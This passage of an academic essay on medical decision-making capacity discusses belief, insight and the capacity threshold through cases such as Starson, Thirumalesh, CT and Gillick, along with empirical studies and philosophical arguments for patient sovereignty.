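The *Re C* test made belief a separate requirement, but the judge applied it leniently. He was satisfied that C believed the information "in his own way", although C was much more hopeful than his surgeon. He also did not count C's delusion that he was a distinguished doctor against him. Such a delusion might well lead a man to discount a surgeon's opinion, but nobody had shown that C's refusal was based on it.

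In *Starson v. Swayze* (2003), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a patient who rejected the diagnosis itself. He had bipolar disorder and a passion for physics. He acknowledged that he had mental problems and was not "normal", but he would not call this an illness. He was willing to have psychotherapy but refused medication because he feared it would dull his thinking. A psychiatrist found him incapable in 1998. Ontario's Consent and Capacity Board, the tribunal that reviews such findings, agreed, reasoning that he did not recognise that he was ill and needed treatment.

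The Supreme Court decided for Starson by six to three. Mr Justice Major held for the majority that, under Ontario's test of understanding and appreciation, a patient need not agree with his doctor's diagnosis as long as he can recognise that the condition affects him, whatever he calls it. The majority also thought the evidence against Starson was too weak and that the Board had let its view of his best interests affect its finding.

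Chief Justice McLachlin, dissenting, argued that a patient might understand an illness in general yet be unable to see that he had it, and so be unable to appreciate what treatment might do for him. This is the best reason for requiring some belief, because a person who thinks he has nothing to treat will see no benefit in a drug. But Starson's main objection was that the drugs would slow his thinking, and he could weigh that drawback whether or not he called his condition an illness.

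### The Thirumalesh litigation

Sudiksha Thirumalesh was 19 and had a rare, incurable mitochondrial disease. According to the Court of Appeal's *Thirumalesh Chellamal Hemachandran v Sudiksha Thirumalesh (Deceased)* (2024), she went into intensive care in Birmingham in August 2022 with pneumonia and Covid and never came off the ventilator. She had dialysis every other day, but she was fully conscious and could speak through a voice box.

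*Wish to die trying to live* (Wellesley, Wilkinson and Moore, 2025) describes a patient whose doctors believed she was dying. The hospital trust applied to the Court of Protection to move her to palliative care, but she wanted to try experimental nucleoside treatment in North America and said she wanted to "die trying to live". She blamed long Covid for her breathing failure and put her chance of some recovery at no more than 50%. Her intensive-care consultant gave her a 25% chance of living until the autumn, and a specialist thought her disease was too advanced for the treatment to help.

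Two psychiatrists gave evidence. One found from the start that she had capacity. The other first reported, after she had refused to speak to him, that she lacked it, relying on her age and on research about long stays in intensive care. He changed his mind after meeting her. By the hearing on 7 August 2023, only the trust maintained that she lacked capacity.

Mrs Justice Roberts nevertheless agreed with the trust. She reasoned that Sudiksha could not use or weigh what her doctors had told her because she did not believe it, and that this differed from accepting the facts and making an unwise decision. English law also requires an impairment of the mind or brain, and nobody had diagnosed one. The judge inferred that Sudiksha's "complete inability to accept the medical reality" probably resulted from an impairment. She therefore treated the disbelief both as the inability to decide and as part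 of the evidence for what had caused it. Sudiksha died on 12 September, before any court had ruled on what treatment was in her best interests.

Her parents appealed, and in July 2024 the Court of Appeal set the finding aside. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity*, a commentary by one of the barristers in the appeal, reproduces much of the reasoning. Lady Justice King traced the belief requirement, which courts had applied for years, to a 2007 judgment in which Mr Justice Munby wrote that a person who does not believe a piece of information does not truly understand it. He had relied on a misreading of *Re MB*, a 1997 case in which the judge said only that a lack of belief may indicate incapacity.

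King also argued from the wording of the Mental Capacity Act, which does not mention belief. If "believe" means the same as "understand" or "use or weigh", it is redundant, and if it means something different, an assessor who looks for it is applying the wrong test. Sudiksha's beliefs about her prognosis were therefore "relevant, but not determinative". King found a second error in Roberts's failure to give sufficient reasons for rejecting the psychiatrists' shared opinion.

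Wilkinson, Moore and Wellesley (2024) welcomed the result in *Court rules that patients have a right to disbelieve doctors*, an article for general readers, but put it more strongly than the judgment does. The Court of Appeal held that disbelief is not enough to prove incapacity. It also accepted that a patient who rejects a verifiable medical consensus may turn out to be unable to understand or weigh the information. The court did not decide whether Sudiksha would have passed the correct test, but with the finding of incapacity set aside, she was again presumed to have capacity.

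King did list facts that would make such a finding hard to justify: Sudiksha was fully conscious, had no identifiable mental illness or loss of brain function, and had the support of a close family. Grisso and Appelbaum's second condition concerns whether a belief comes from a damaged mind, and these facts all suggest that hers did not. Casemine's summary of the case, *Hemachandran & Anor v Thirumalesh & Anor*, notes that the court distinguished an earlier decision, *An NHS Trust v XB*, in which a patient's disbelief had come from mental illness and the court had found incapacity.

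A finding of capacity would not have entitled Sudiksha to everything she wanted. As Wellesley and colleagues point out, a capable patient may refuse any treatment but cannot insist on one that her doctors believe has no prospect of success. She could have refused palliative care, but her doctors might still have declined to continue dialysis.

### Insight after Thirumalesh

Psychiatrists often say that a patient "lacks insight", meaning that she does not recognise her illness or its effects. Six months after the Thirumalesh appeal, a judge had to decide whether a lack of insight was enough to show incapacity, now that disbelief alone was not.

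The Court of Protection's *CT (Capacity), Re* (2025) concerned a man in his fifties with a childhood brain injury, epilepsy and a long history of addiction and homelessness. The dispute was over whether he could decide where to live and what care to accept. Of the nine assessments in evidence, five found that he lacked capacity and three found that he had it. In the ninth, two doctors and a social work manager assessed him together, and the doctors disagreed with the manager.

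The first judge found that CT lacked capacity, largely because CT could not take account of his own impairments and how they affected his decisions. The Official Solicitor, who represented CT, called this circular. On the judge's approach, CT could not weigh the impact of his mental impairment because of that impairment, and almost anyone with a similar condition would fail the same way. Also, nobody had told CT that he was expected to consider his impairments, or helped him to do so.

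On appeal, Mrs Justice Theis rejected the use of insight as a shortcut in assessing capacity. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, insight and professional cultures* calls her ruling "the companion piece" to *Thirumalesh*. Assessors may still refer to a lack of insight, but according to Mental Health Law Online's *CT v London Borough of Lambeth [2025] EWCOP 6 (T3)*, those who rely on it must record what they mean by it and how it affects the person's ability to make the decision.

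This demand is sensible because insight matters to some decisions and not to others. Suppose a woman with severe memory loss says that her memory is excellent. If she wants to go home and manage her own insulin, she is mistaken about something her plan depends on. If she is refusing a hip operation because she has had enough of hospitals, her opinion of her memory may be irrelevant to her decision.

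### Deference or delusion

If a patient must believe her adviser to be judged competent, she has the final say only while she accepts the adviser's account of the facts. She can still choose among the options, but the adviser decides what is true of each. If belief does not matter at all, however, the woman with gangrenous feet can refuse the amputation and die expecting her feet to heal, and few people would say that respects her wishes.

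*Unreasonable reasons*, an article on the norms behind capacity assessment, argues against any rule that a patient must believe the true facts about her diagnosis and treatment. No clear line separates the facts she would have to accept from those she could reject. Medical advice depends on the best evidence available at the time, expectations of a treatment's benefits vary considerably, and many psychiatric diagnoses are controversial. Such a rule would also be hard to reconcile with a legal system committed to freedom of belief.

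In practice, whether a patient believes the advice has mattered a good deal. The drafters of the Mental Capacity Act deliberately left out the word "appreciation". Yet *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* found that appreciation was the largest category of reasons that English judges and expert witnesses gave for their conclusions on capacity. According to *Broad concepts and messy realities*, the study covered 131 judgments from 2008 to 2018, so all of them predate the Thirumalesh appeal. Many of the appreciation cases involved delusions, where one would expect belief to matter. The Swedish psychiatrists interviewed for *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry* went further and typically thought that a patient must hold certain beliefs about her illness and her need for treatment, which comes close to requiring her to agree.

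Wellesley and colleagues would distinguish patients who are unable to believe their doctors from those who are unwilling to. On this view, a man with persecutory delusions may be incapable of trusting anything a doctor tells him, whereas a vaccine sceptic could believe the doctors but chooses not to. The distinction is attractive, but it assumes that people have at least some control over their beliefs, which philosophers dispute. A committed sceptic probably can't simply decide to trust vaccines. The distinction is also hard to apply at the bedside, because "I can't believe that" and "I won't believe that" often describe the same state of mind.

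They also argue that a belief held by a whole family is more likely to come from shared values than from one person's disordered mind, although they acknowledge that a group can be deluded too. Sudiksha's family shared her hopes, and nobody suggested that her parents lacked capacity. Such agreement is useful evidence in a patient's favour, but its absence should count much less against them. Appel's distruster may have reached his opinion of science alone, and the rule against outcome tests exists largely to protect people with eccentric views.

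Another approach is to narrow the test. *Complexities of competency and informed consent*, an article about patients who are unaware of their illness, discusses a proposal to find incapacity only where a patient holds plainly false beliefs or denies symptoms that anyone can observe. The woman with gangrene would fail this test, while Starson, who acknowledged his mental problems, and Sudiksha, who acknowledged that her condition was progressive, would probably pass. The depressed man offered ECT might also pass, because he denied no symptom and nobody can prove in advance that a particular patient will not be in the unlucky 10%. Yet he was wrong to be certain, and his illness caused that certainty. A test based only on the content of a belief will tend to miss cases like his.

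Grisso and Appelbaum's conditions do better because they consider both what a patient believes and what causes the belief. By these conditions, the depressed man and the woman with gangrene both lack appreciation, while the Christian Scientist and the lifelong distruster keep the final say. But the assessor's own values still affect the judgment. *‘Radical Interpretation’ and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* doubts that anyone can assess capacity on purely procedural grounds, and the condition that a belief be "substantially irrational" shows why, since the assessor has to compare the belief with what she thinks a reasonable person could believe.

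The test therefore depends mainly on the second condition, which protects patients only if the evidence of impairment is independent of the disagreement. Suppose Mr Doyle had insisted that the scan belonged to another man. The assessor could show him his name on it and ask why he thinks there has been a mix-up and what would change his mind. If he answers, "They lost my blood test last month, so do it again and I'll believe you," he is suspicious but has a reason. If he says that the nurse swapped the scans because she is after his house, and a second scan makes no difference, the assessor has found a fault in his thinking that she could describe to someone who took no view on the operation. If she can report only that he still doesn't believe the surgeon, she has not overcome the presumption that he can decide.

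## The threshold: how little ability is enough

A person is judged either to have capacity or to lack it, so an assessor needs some idea of how much ability is enough. In *Risk and Capacity*, Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin (2023) point out that at least three of the four abilities in the Mental Capacity Act vary by degree. A patient's understanding, for instance, may be superficial or profound. The threshold is low in both ethics and law, and most people who meet it understand less about their treatment than their doctors might hope.

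### A standard that most adults must pass

The main limit on the threshold is that it must be low enough for most ordinary adults to have capacity most of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this requirement "inclusivity", and a theory that failed to meet it could be rejected for that reason alone. Outside hospitals, people make most of their own choices, including ones that harm them. Informed consent arose to give patients more power, so a test that left them much less free in hospital than at home would defeat that purpose.

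Writers on the four abilities usually avoid a demanding standard of understanding and tend to leave "reasoning" vague because they want the test to be inclusive. They may ask for consistency or some weighing of risks and benefits, but a high and specific standard might disqualify most patients.

Evidence suggests that this worry is realistic. In *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*, Grisso and Appelbaum (1995) tested 249 people in three community groups, none of whom had the illnesses under study. Each person heard about an imaginary patient with several treatment options, recommended one and explained why. Depending on the group, 29% to 43% got the lowest rating for comparing the treatments, and 27% to 39% did for seeking more information. An assessor who required either skill would have failed about a third of these people.

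This does not show that healthy adults decide well. A critic could say that if a third of people choose a treatment without comparing it with the others, then a third choose badly. Inclusivity reflects a moral commitment to letting people choose even if they choose badly, which doesn't rebut the criticism.

Inclusivity also does not fix the exact level of the threshold, because several levels may let nearly all healthy adults through. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* compared two sets of cut-offs for consent to research, with 15 healthy older people as the comparison group. The researchers set the first two standard deviations below the healthy group's average. These cut-offs were still demanding because the healthy group did so well, with ten of the 15 getting full marks for understanding. The second set came from the judgement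 of three psychiatrists and included a cut-off of 18 points out of 26 for understanding. All 15 healthy people met the psychiatrists' cut-offs, but so did eight people with Alzheimer's disease who failed the stricter ones. The researchers could not tell whether the psychiatrists were lenient because they favoured research, because they favoured the patients, or for some other reason.

### Understanding in broad terms

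English law has often required people to understand information "in broad terms". The 1990 Code of Practice set a similar standard for psychiatric patients, and the Law Commission made the phrase central to its own proposals. Its 1995 report, *Mental Incapacity*, recommended that nobody should count as unable to understand information if they could understand an explanation in broad terms and simple language.

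Parliament left "broad terms" out of the 2005 Act, but the new wording does not seem to have raised the threshold. Judges have since held that a person needs to understand the salient facts, but not every detail of each option.

Section 3 of the Act, however, counts the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each choice, and of making no choice, as relevant information (Mental Health Law Online, *MCA s3 text*). Mr Doyle, the widower with bowel cancer, needs to know that the operation might cure him or kill him, and that with a stent the cancer will keep growing. He doesn't need to know how a surgeon joins two ends of bowel.

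*King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C* (2015) shows how the courts apply this standard to a choice that many people find shocking. C was a 50-year-old woman whose kidneys had failed after she overdosed on paracetamol. Her doctors thought she would probably recover with dialysis, but she refused to continue it. She had lived for excitement, looks and money, and she did not want to grow old and poor without what she called her "sparkle". She also feared long treatment and lasting disability. The hospital argued that she could not use or weigh information about her good prognosis.

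Mr Justice MacDonald disagreed. He found that C knew about the prognosis and had weighed it, but that it mattered less to her than it would to most people. Her daughters supported this finding by describing the refusal as in keeping with how she had always lived. The judge accepted that her decision was unwise by ordinary standards and would horrify many people. But he held that the hospital had not proved that she lacked capacity, and she died soon afterwards.

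The case suggests that English law does not require patients to have conventional values. It is weaker evidence that the law requires very little of patients, though it is sometimes treated as proof of that. C was articulate and understood her situation fairly well, so the judge did not have to decide how little understanding would have been enough.

### Who falls below the threshold

The MacArthur study is still one of the most careful attempts to measure how many patients have serious trouble with the four abilities. Grisso and Appelbaum recruited 75 people in hospital with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, 92 with major depression and 82 with heart disease (the angina group). They matched each patient with a community member of the same sex and race and of similar age and education.

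The researchers used three instruments, which were longer forerunners of the MacCAT-T. One tested whether people could explain information about a disorder and its treatment, another tested whether patients acknowledged their illness and the possible value of treatment, and the third scored their reasoning. For understanding and reasoning, the researchers set the cut-offs so that fewer than 5% of any community group would fall below them. The low failure rate among healthy people was therefore built into the scoring.

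| Below the cut-off | Schizophrenia | Depression | Angina | Community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 28% | 5% | 7% | 2% |
| Reasoning | 24% | 8% | 0% | 2% |
| Appreciation | 23% | 12% | 2% | not tested |
| At least one ability | 52% | 24% | 12% | 4% |

About three quarters of the patients with schizophrenia performed adequately on each of the three measures, but only 48% performed adequately on all of them, because different patients had trouble with different abilities. A legislature that requires all three abilities may therefore exclude many more people than one that requires only understanding, even if it sets each threshold at the same level.

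Grisso and Appelbaum warn that a low score means only a greater risk of failing a legal test, since the ability a patient needs depends on the decision. The study therefore doesn't show that 52% of these patients lacked capacity. It probably missed some of the most impaired patients, though, because treating clinicians asked the researchers not to approach people who were too disturbed. The community figure of 4% also slightly understates impairment, because people with no illness to acknowledge did not take the appreciation test.

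Later reviews, which combine many smaller studies, give little support to the common assumption that incapacity is mainly a psychiatric problem. *Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?* (2011) covered 43 studies of adults without severe mental illness and found incapacity in 2.8% of healthy older people and 26% of patients on general medical wards. *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity* (Lepping, Stanly and Turner, 2015) found average rates of 34% in medical settings and 45% in psychiatric ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Another review, of psychiatric patients, summarised in *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients*, found that a median of 29% were unable to make treatment decisions.

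Estimates of how many patients lack capacity also vary a great deal, and much of the variation comes from how researchers define and count incapacity. *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients* (Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues, 2024) describes a team that assessed 215 inpatients with the MacCAT-T and counted a patient as wholly incapable only if the total score was below 2. On that criterion, 1.86% of the patients (four people) lacked capacity. Under the Irish legal criteria, 34.9% of the same sample (about 75 people) did.

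Capacity also varies with the stage of treatment. In another study that Marcó-García and colleagues reviewed, 24.3% of patients lacked capacity on admission, but only 5.4% did at follow-up. A patient who falls below the threshold at first may be well above it a few weeks later, so delaying a decision can sometimes let him make it himself.

Estimates of incapacity also depend on which patients are counted. In a study of 302 consecutive emergency admissions to medical wards, researchers interviewed 159 patients and judged that 31% of them lacked capacity. Another 72 were unconscious, severely confused or unable to express a choice. Including them raises the figure to at least 40% of all 302, even if everyone who refused an interview or spoke no English had capacity. Hospital records can give a much higher figure. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* found incapacity in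 63.6% of admissions with a recorded assessment, but staff are more likely to assess patients whose capacity they already doubt.

High rates of incapacity on wards are consistent with inclusivity, which concerns ordinary adults most of the time, because acutely ill people are in an unusual state. Clinicians often miss this incapacity. *Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?* reports that they recognised only 42% of the patients who lacked capacity, although they were usually right when they did suspect it. In the study of emergency admissions, the medical teams had identified only 12 of 50 such patients. The threshold on a busy ward is therefore lower in practice than the one researchers apply, because many patients who would fail a capacity interview are never interviewed.

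Most of these patients probably agree to treatment. Grisso and Appelbaum cite research in which about 7% of psychiatric inpatients refused treatment. Among their own patients with schizophrenia, between 23% and 52% may have had substantially impaired abilities. If doctors question capacity mainly when a patient refuses, they will miss most of the people who have trouble deciding. Someone who agrees without understanding will usually get the treatment her doctors recommend, so overlooking her impairment may do her no harm. But she can't tell if the recommendation is poor. Grisso and Appelbaum mention unpublished data suggesting that patients with impaired abilities are more likely to receive substandard care.

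### What people above the threshold understand

Healthy people with no reason to be upset forget or misunderstand much of what they hear. Community members in the MacArthur study listened to five paragraphs about a disorder and its treatments, then explained them in their own words. Their average scores were between 6.1 and 6.7 out of 10.

Real patients have more at stake, and often more to take in. In *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer*, Sommerlatte, Schneider and colleagues (2026) interviewed 56 people with advanced lung, oesophageal or liver cancer at two German university hospitals. The patients had received information and consented to treatment but had not yet started it. On the MacCAT-T, they averaged 3.33 out of 6 for understanding and 4.84 out of 8 for reasoning. They did better on appreciation, averaging 3.46 out of 4.

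The interviewers' notes are more worrying than the averages because they show that many patients did not know whether their disease was curable, what stage it had reached or how urgently they needed treatment. Hardly any mentioned that they could choose care aimed only at relieving symptoms. A patient who doesn't know that her cancer is incurable may accept months of side effects in the hope of a cure. If she also doesn't know that she could choose only symptom relief, she cannot compare that option with chemotherapy.

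Sommerlatte and colleagues rightly do not conclude that these patients lacked capacity. The MacCAT-T has no validated cut-off, a telephone interview tests memory and fluency as well as understanding, and the study had no healthy comparison group. The researchers expected distress to explain some of the poor scores, since more than half of those who completed the questionnaire had clinically relevant anxiety or depression. They found no significant association between distress and MacCAT-T performance, but a sample this small could easily miss a modest one.

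Research on clinical trials gives a more detailed picture, because volunteers have to understand some unfamiliar ideas. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which treatment, and some participants may get a placebo, a dummy treatment with no active ingredient. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled 103 studies of people who had agreed to take part in trials. The proportion who understood each point was roughly:

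- freedom to withdraw: 76%
- risks and side effects: 67%
- availability of other treatment after withdrawing: 64%
- placebo: 53%
- randomisation: 52%

Only 55% could name at least one risk. The pooled studies asked different questions and set different standards for a correct answer, so the order of the results is more informative than the exact percentages. People seem to grasp their right to leave a trial more easily than its design, perhaps because that right resembles something they know from ordinary life. Many expect a doctor to choose the best treatment for them, and randomisation contradicts that expectation.

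Patients may understand ordinary treatment no better. *Informed consent: how much and what do patients understand?* (Falagas and colleagues, 2009) reviewed research on surgical patients as well as trial participants. Surgical patients had an adequate overall understanding in only 6 of the 21 studies with relevant data, and an adequate understanding of the risks in 5 of 14.

If assessors required every patient to have understood the risks and alternatives, many operations and trials would have to stop. The usual way to avoid this is to distinguish the ability to understand from having understood. Roth, Meisel and Lidz listed these as separate tests in 1977, and the test in the Mental Capacity Act is whether a person is *unable* to understand. A patient who missed the option of palliative care because her doctor spent ten seconds on it may have full capacity. Her consent is poorly informed,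 but her doctor can remedy that by explaining the option properly, without a surrogate.

The MacArthur results support the distinction. The researchers first gave the whole disclosure at once, then repeated it one paragraph at a time and tested each part. The community groups' averages rose to between 8.1 and 8.7 out of 10. The patients with schizophrenia improved from 4.7 to 6.2, although a severely disturbed minority still did poorly. Many of the errors after the first disclosure therefore came from having to absorb so much at once, not from a fixed inability to understand.

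An assessor can't observe an ability directly. She has to infer it from what a patient understands after a fair explanation, so a poor explanation can make her judgment unreliable. If Mr Doyle's surgeon mumbles the explanation and the assessor does the same, she may mistake his confusion for a sign of dementia.

The distinction also offers only limited reassurance. People get the final say if they *could* understand their options, but many of the cancer patients had already consented without knowing the most important fact about their disease. Their capacity justified asking them to decide, but it could not make up for the information they lacked.

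### Predicting how it will feel

Even a patient who has all the facts may misjudge what they will mean for her life. Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings affective forecasting, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites numerous studies in which most people do it poorly.

*Ignorance of hedonic adaptation to hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared the moods of 49 dialysis patients and 49 matched healthy people. Both groups carried handheld computers for a week and reported their mood when prompted at random moments. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy group's, but when the healthy people predicted how they would feel on dialysis, they expected to be much less happy than the patients actually were. The patients had chosen to stay on dialysis, and those who found it unbearable may have stopped or died, so someone starting treatment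 cannot be sure of adapting as well. Still, the gap suggests that people imagine the clinic and the needles and forget how much of their ordinary life will continue.

Mr Doyle may have made the same mistake when he said that he couldn't walk the dog with a bag. Plenty of people with a stoma bag walk their dogs. His doctor should tell him so, and it might change his mind.

But poor forecasting is a weak reason to take the decision away from him. A surrogate would have to make the same forecast about someone else's feelings, and a healthy surgeon who has never worn a bag might be no better at it. An assessor needs evidence that the patient is worse at deciding than ordinary people are, and a mistake nearly everyone makes is not evidence of that.

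### Adolescents who pass the test

If the four abilities were enough for final authority, a teenager who had them would have the same authority as an adult. Several studies suggest that many teenagers have them.

In *The competency of children and adolescents to make informed treatment decisions*, Weithorn and Campbell (1982) gave hypothetical medical and psychological problems to 96 healthy people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21. The 14-year-olds generally did as well as the adults. The 9-year-olds were worse at understanding and reasoning, but they tended to choose the same sensible options. In *Accuracy of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research*, Hein and colleagues (2014) used the research version of the MacArthur interview with 161 patients aged 6 to 18 who were eligible for real studies, and compared the results with expert judgements. Children over about 11 generally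 seemed competent to consent, and those under about nine and a half generally did not.

English law accepts part of this. In *Gillick* (1985), a mother challenged government guidance that let doctors give contraceptive advice to girls under 16 without telling their parents. The House of Lords rejected her challenge by three to two. Lord Scarman held that a child can consent to treatment once she has enough understanding and intelligence to "understand fully what is proposed". Lawyers now call such a child "Gillick competent".

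The word "fully" sets a higher standard than the law sets for adults. An adult needs to understand the salient facts, and the law presumes that he can. A girl of 15 has to show her competence, and Lord Scarman expected her to understand the moral and family questions around contraception as well as the medical ones. Many adults could not pass such a test, but they are not required to take it.

A competent young person does not have final authority to refuse treatment. In *Re E* (1990), a 15-year-old Jehovah's Witness with leukaemia refused blood transfusions. The judge thought him intelligent and sincere but found that he did not fully grasp how he would die, and allowed the hospital to treat him. He continued to refuse as an adult, and died. In *Re W* (1992), which concerned a 16-year-old with anorexia, the Court of Appeal went further and held that a court can override even a competent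 minor's refusal. It confirmed in 2021 that judges could authorise transfusions for two Jehovah's Witnesses aged 16 and 17, although both had capacity.

Some American states have a "mature minor" doctrine that lets certain adolescents make medical decisions without their parents. In *Cardwell v. Bechtol* (1987), the Supreme Court of Tennessee applied the old common-law "rule of sevens". A child under 7 cannot consent, one between 7 and 14 is presumed to lack capacity, and one over 14 is presumed to have it. Two years later, in *In re E.G.*, the Supreme Court of Illinois recognised that a mature 17-year-old could refuse transfusions, but said that courts should balance this right against state interests such as preserving life. Many states have no such general doctrine, so a 17-year-old's authority may depend on the state where she is treated.

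One explanation is that capacity interviews miss abilities that teenagers are still developing. *Are adolescents less mature than adults?* (Steinberg et al., 2009) found that general thinking skills reach adult levels by about 16, whereas impulse control and resistance to peer pressure keep developing into adulthood. A quiet interview about an imaginary illness mainly tests the skills that mature early. But this explanation does not fit every case. A 16-year-old who has discussed a transfusion for weeks with doctors and family is hardly acting on impulse, and some adults remain impulsive all their lives yet keep the final say over their care.

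Another explanation is that age limits are a convenient approximation. Parents are already responsible for a child, whereas depriving an adult of authority means finding someone else to take over. For most young people the limit is also temporary. A girl who cannot refuse a vaccination at 15 will be able to refuse the next one at 18. This is a reasonable defence of an age limit for routine decisions. It does little to justify the limit for a boy who may spend the years until he is 18 receiving treatment that his religion forbids, and it does not justify overruling someone whom a court has already found competent.

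One could also conclude that the law is wrong and that competent adolescents should have the same authority as adults. Anyone who thinks the four abilities are sufficient would have to agree, to be consistent. But if Hein and colleagues are right about when these abilities develop, some 12-year-olds could then refuse treatment that would save their lives, which many supporters of this position might not accept.

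More plausibly, an adult has final authority because he is an adult, not because he has the four abilities. He keeps it unless someone proves that he cannot decide. A child starts without it and may gain some of it by showing ability, but a court can still overrule her. A man of 40 can therefore be free to refuse a transfusion when a girl of 15 with the same score on the same interview is not. Some reason other than their scores must justify treating adults differently.

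## Final authority without expertise: why the less informed person decides

If an adult's final say does not depend on her score in an interview, it needs some other justification, which is hard to find in medicine because the doctors she may overrule usually know far more than she does. Plato thought the experts should decide. He wrote in the *Republic* that a sick man must go to the physician, and that people who need governing must likewise go to someone able to govern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that most people now reject both conclusions, but that the usual defence of democracy does not apply to medicine.

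That defence relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and large majorities do better still. In medical decisions, the theorem favours the doctors. Suppose three doctors judge independently whether surgery would prolong the life of Mr Doyle, the widower who wants a stent for his bowel cancer. If each is right 70% of the time, their majority will be right about 78% of the time. But Mr Doyle, a layman with early dementia, can refuse surgery if he has capacity, even if all three think it would prolong his life.

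### Knowing one's own values

One defence of his veto is that a patient knows best what is good for her. Bioethicists often borrow it from John Stuart Mill, who thought that people usually judge their own good better than others do and care about it more. The argument runs as follows:

1. Which treatment is best for a patient depends on what she values as well as on the medical facts.
2. Her doctor can tell her the facts, but has little training in finding out what she values.
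3. Once she has the facts, she is therefore the best judge of which treatment is best for her.
4. The best judge should decide.

It is hard to deny that values matter. A surgeon may know how often a joined bowel leaks, but she hasn't been trained to judge how many months of life are worth giving up to be at home with a dog. It is less certain that she can pass on the facts, since many patients consent without understanding them.

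The main objection to letting the patient decide is that someone else may be the better judge. People are bad at predicting how they will feel, and a patient's family, friends and doctors may all agree that she is making a mistake. Defenders of a view they call Confucian argue that the family should decide, because its members know the patient well and there are several of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consent adds that algorithms or language models may one day reliably predict that patients like her will be glad to have had a treatment she is refusing. If the best judge should decide, then whoever could read that prediction would decide for her.

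A defender can reply that the doctor should give the patient the prediction along with the other facts. If she hears that 90 out of 100 similar patients were glad they had the operation, she can ask whether she resembles them in the ways that matter to her. C, who refused dialysis because she had lost her "sparkle", did not resemble most people, and a forecast based on ordinary patients might well have been wrong about her. Gladness afterwards is also imperfect evidence, because some experiences change what a person cares about, so a patient may end up glad by standards she did not hold when she chose.

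This is a good reply to rough predictions, but it gets weaker as the predictions improve. The argument is also weak for patients whose refusal is plainly bad for them. Some Jehovah's Witnesses believe that they must refuse blood, but not that a transfusion forced on them would damn them or compromise their integrity. A man with these beliefs might wake after a forced transfusion, feel no guilt, and live happily for another thirty years. Forcing the transfusion on him would still be a clear breach of informed consent. Patients' knowledge of their own values is a good reason to let most patients decide most of the time, but it can't explain why they keep the final say when they are wrong.

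### A will that settles the matter

The sovereignty argument does not depend on the patient being right. *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll, 2012) develops it through the example of Bob, who has had a stroke and needs surgery to place a feeding tube. Bob understands that the risks are minimal and that he needs the tube to survive, but he doesn't think the surgery is worth the risk. His doctor may try to change his mind, but she must not operate if he still refuses.

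Suppose she leaves him alone for a different reason. She works out what would be best for Bob, counting getting his own way as part of his good, and this tips the balance against surgery. She tells him she has decided against it because he doesn't want it. Bob gets what he wants because he wants it, but he can fairly complain that the decision wasn't hers to make.

In Groll's terms, Bob's will is "substantially decisive" if the doctor weighs it with everything else and it happens to outweigh the rest. It is "structurally decisive" if it settles the matter, so that she no longer asks whether following it would be good for him. Groll thinks a competent patient's will should be structurally decisive, like an order from someone entitled to give it.

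The comparison with orders also explains how a doctor can be the expert without being in charge. If she knows that a claim is false, she has no reason to believe it just because a patient makes it. But she can have a reason to comply with a demand that she knows will do no good, because the patient has the right to make it. Bob's doctor can therefore still think that he is mistaken, and she remains the expert on what the tube would do for him, but he decides whether he gets one.

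Set out in steps, the sovereignty argument is:

1. What happens to a person's body and life is, within limits, hers to decide.
2. When a decision is hers, other people must act on what she decides and not on their own view of her good.
3. A decision does not stop being hers because she makes it badly.
4. Her refusal of treatment therefore settles the matter, however much more her doctor knows.

The case for giving the less informed person the final say depends on the claim that the decision is hers. Gerald Dworkin, quoted in the Stanford entry, supports this claim by pointing out that a man can move out of a house his architect has spoiled but cannot move out of his body. The philosopher David Enoch gives a more trivial example in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). His daughter, worried about his health, sometimes refuses to pass him the salt. None of his deep commitments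 depends on a salty dinner, but if he insists and she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, because he should have the last say over the salt in his own food.

In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) concludes that "autonomy" covers two values. Non-alienation is living in line with one's deep commitments, and sovereignty is having the last word. They usually go together, but Enoch explains that someone who stops a weak-willed man from breaking his own resolutions may bring the man's life closer to his commitments and still violate his sovereignty.

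The distinction limits what a perfect prediction could justify. When a patient arrives unconscious, she has made no decision for the doctor to override, and what she would have chosen can matter a great deal. Her likely choice is a reason to transfuse most patients, but to hesitate if the patient is a Christian Scientist. Once she is awake and refusing, what she would have chosen under other conditions cannot replace her actual choice. Enoch allows some room for interpretation. Correcting an apparent mistake in a composer's score may respect her sovereignty, but not if she is standing there insisting that it is no mistake. Similarly, a nurse can query a consent form that names the wrong leg, but she can't treat a considered refusal as a clerical error.

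Van Oosterum groups Enoch and Groll as defenders of an "exclusionary strategy", on which a person's will excludes other people's reasons about her own good, but not every reason. A patient who demands the next available kidney has no right to jump the queue, however autonomous the demand. Groll also thinks that Bob could refuse surgery without being entitled to demand it, because a doctor may have reasons for declining that have nothing to do with him. On one version of the view, Bob could at least insist that the doctor not decline solely for his own good. This would give patients more control than they have in ordinary practice, where surgeons regularly turn down operations that they expect to do the patient more harm than good. Perhaps such a surgeon is refusing to take part in something she thinks wrong, rather than claiming a say over the patient's life.

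### Why require any capacity at all

The obvious objection to the sovereignty argument is that it seems to give the final say even to patients who aren't competent to decide. Groll's second patient, Carl, needs the same tube as Bob and refuses it just as firmly. But Carl is confused about where he is, doesn't adequately grasp the risks and benefits, and has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor. Since Bob keeps his authority even when he is wrong, we need some other reason why Carl should lose his.

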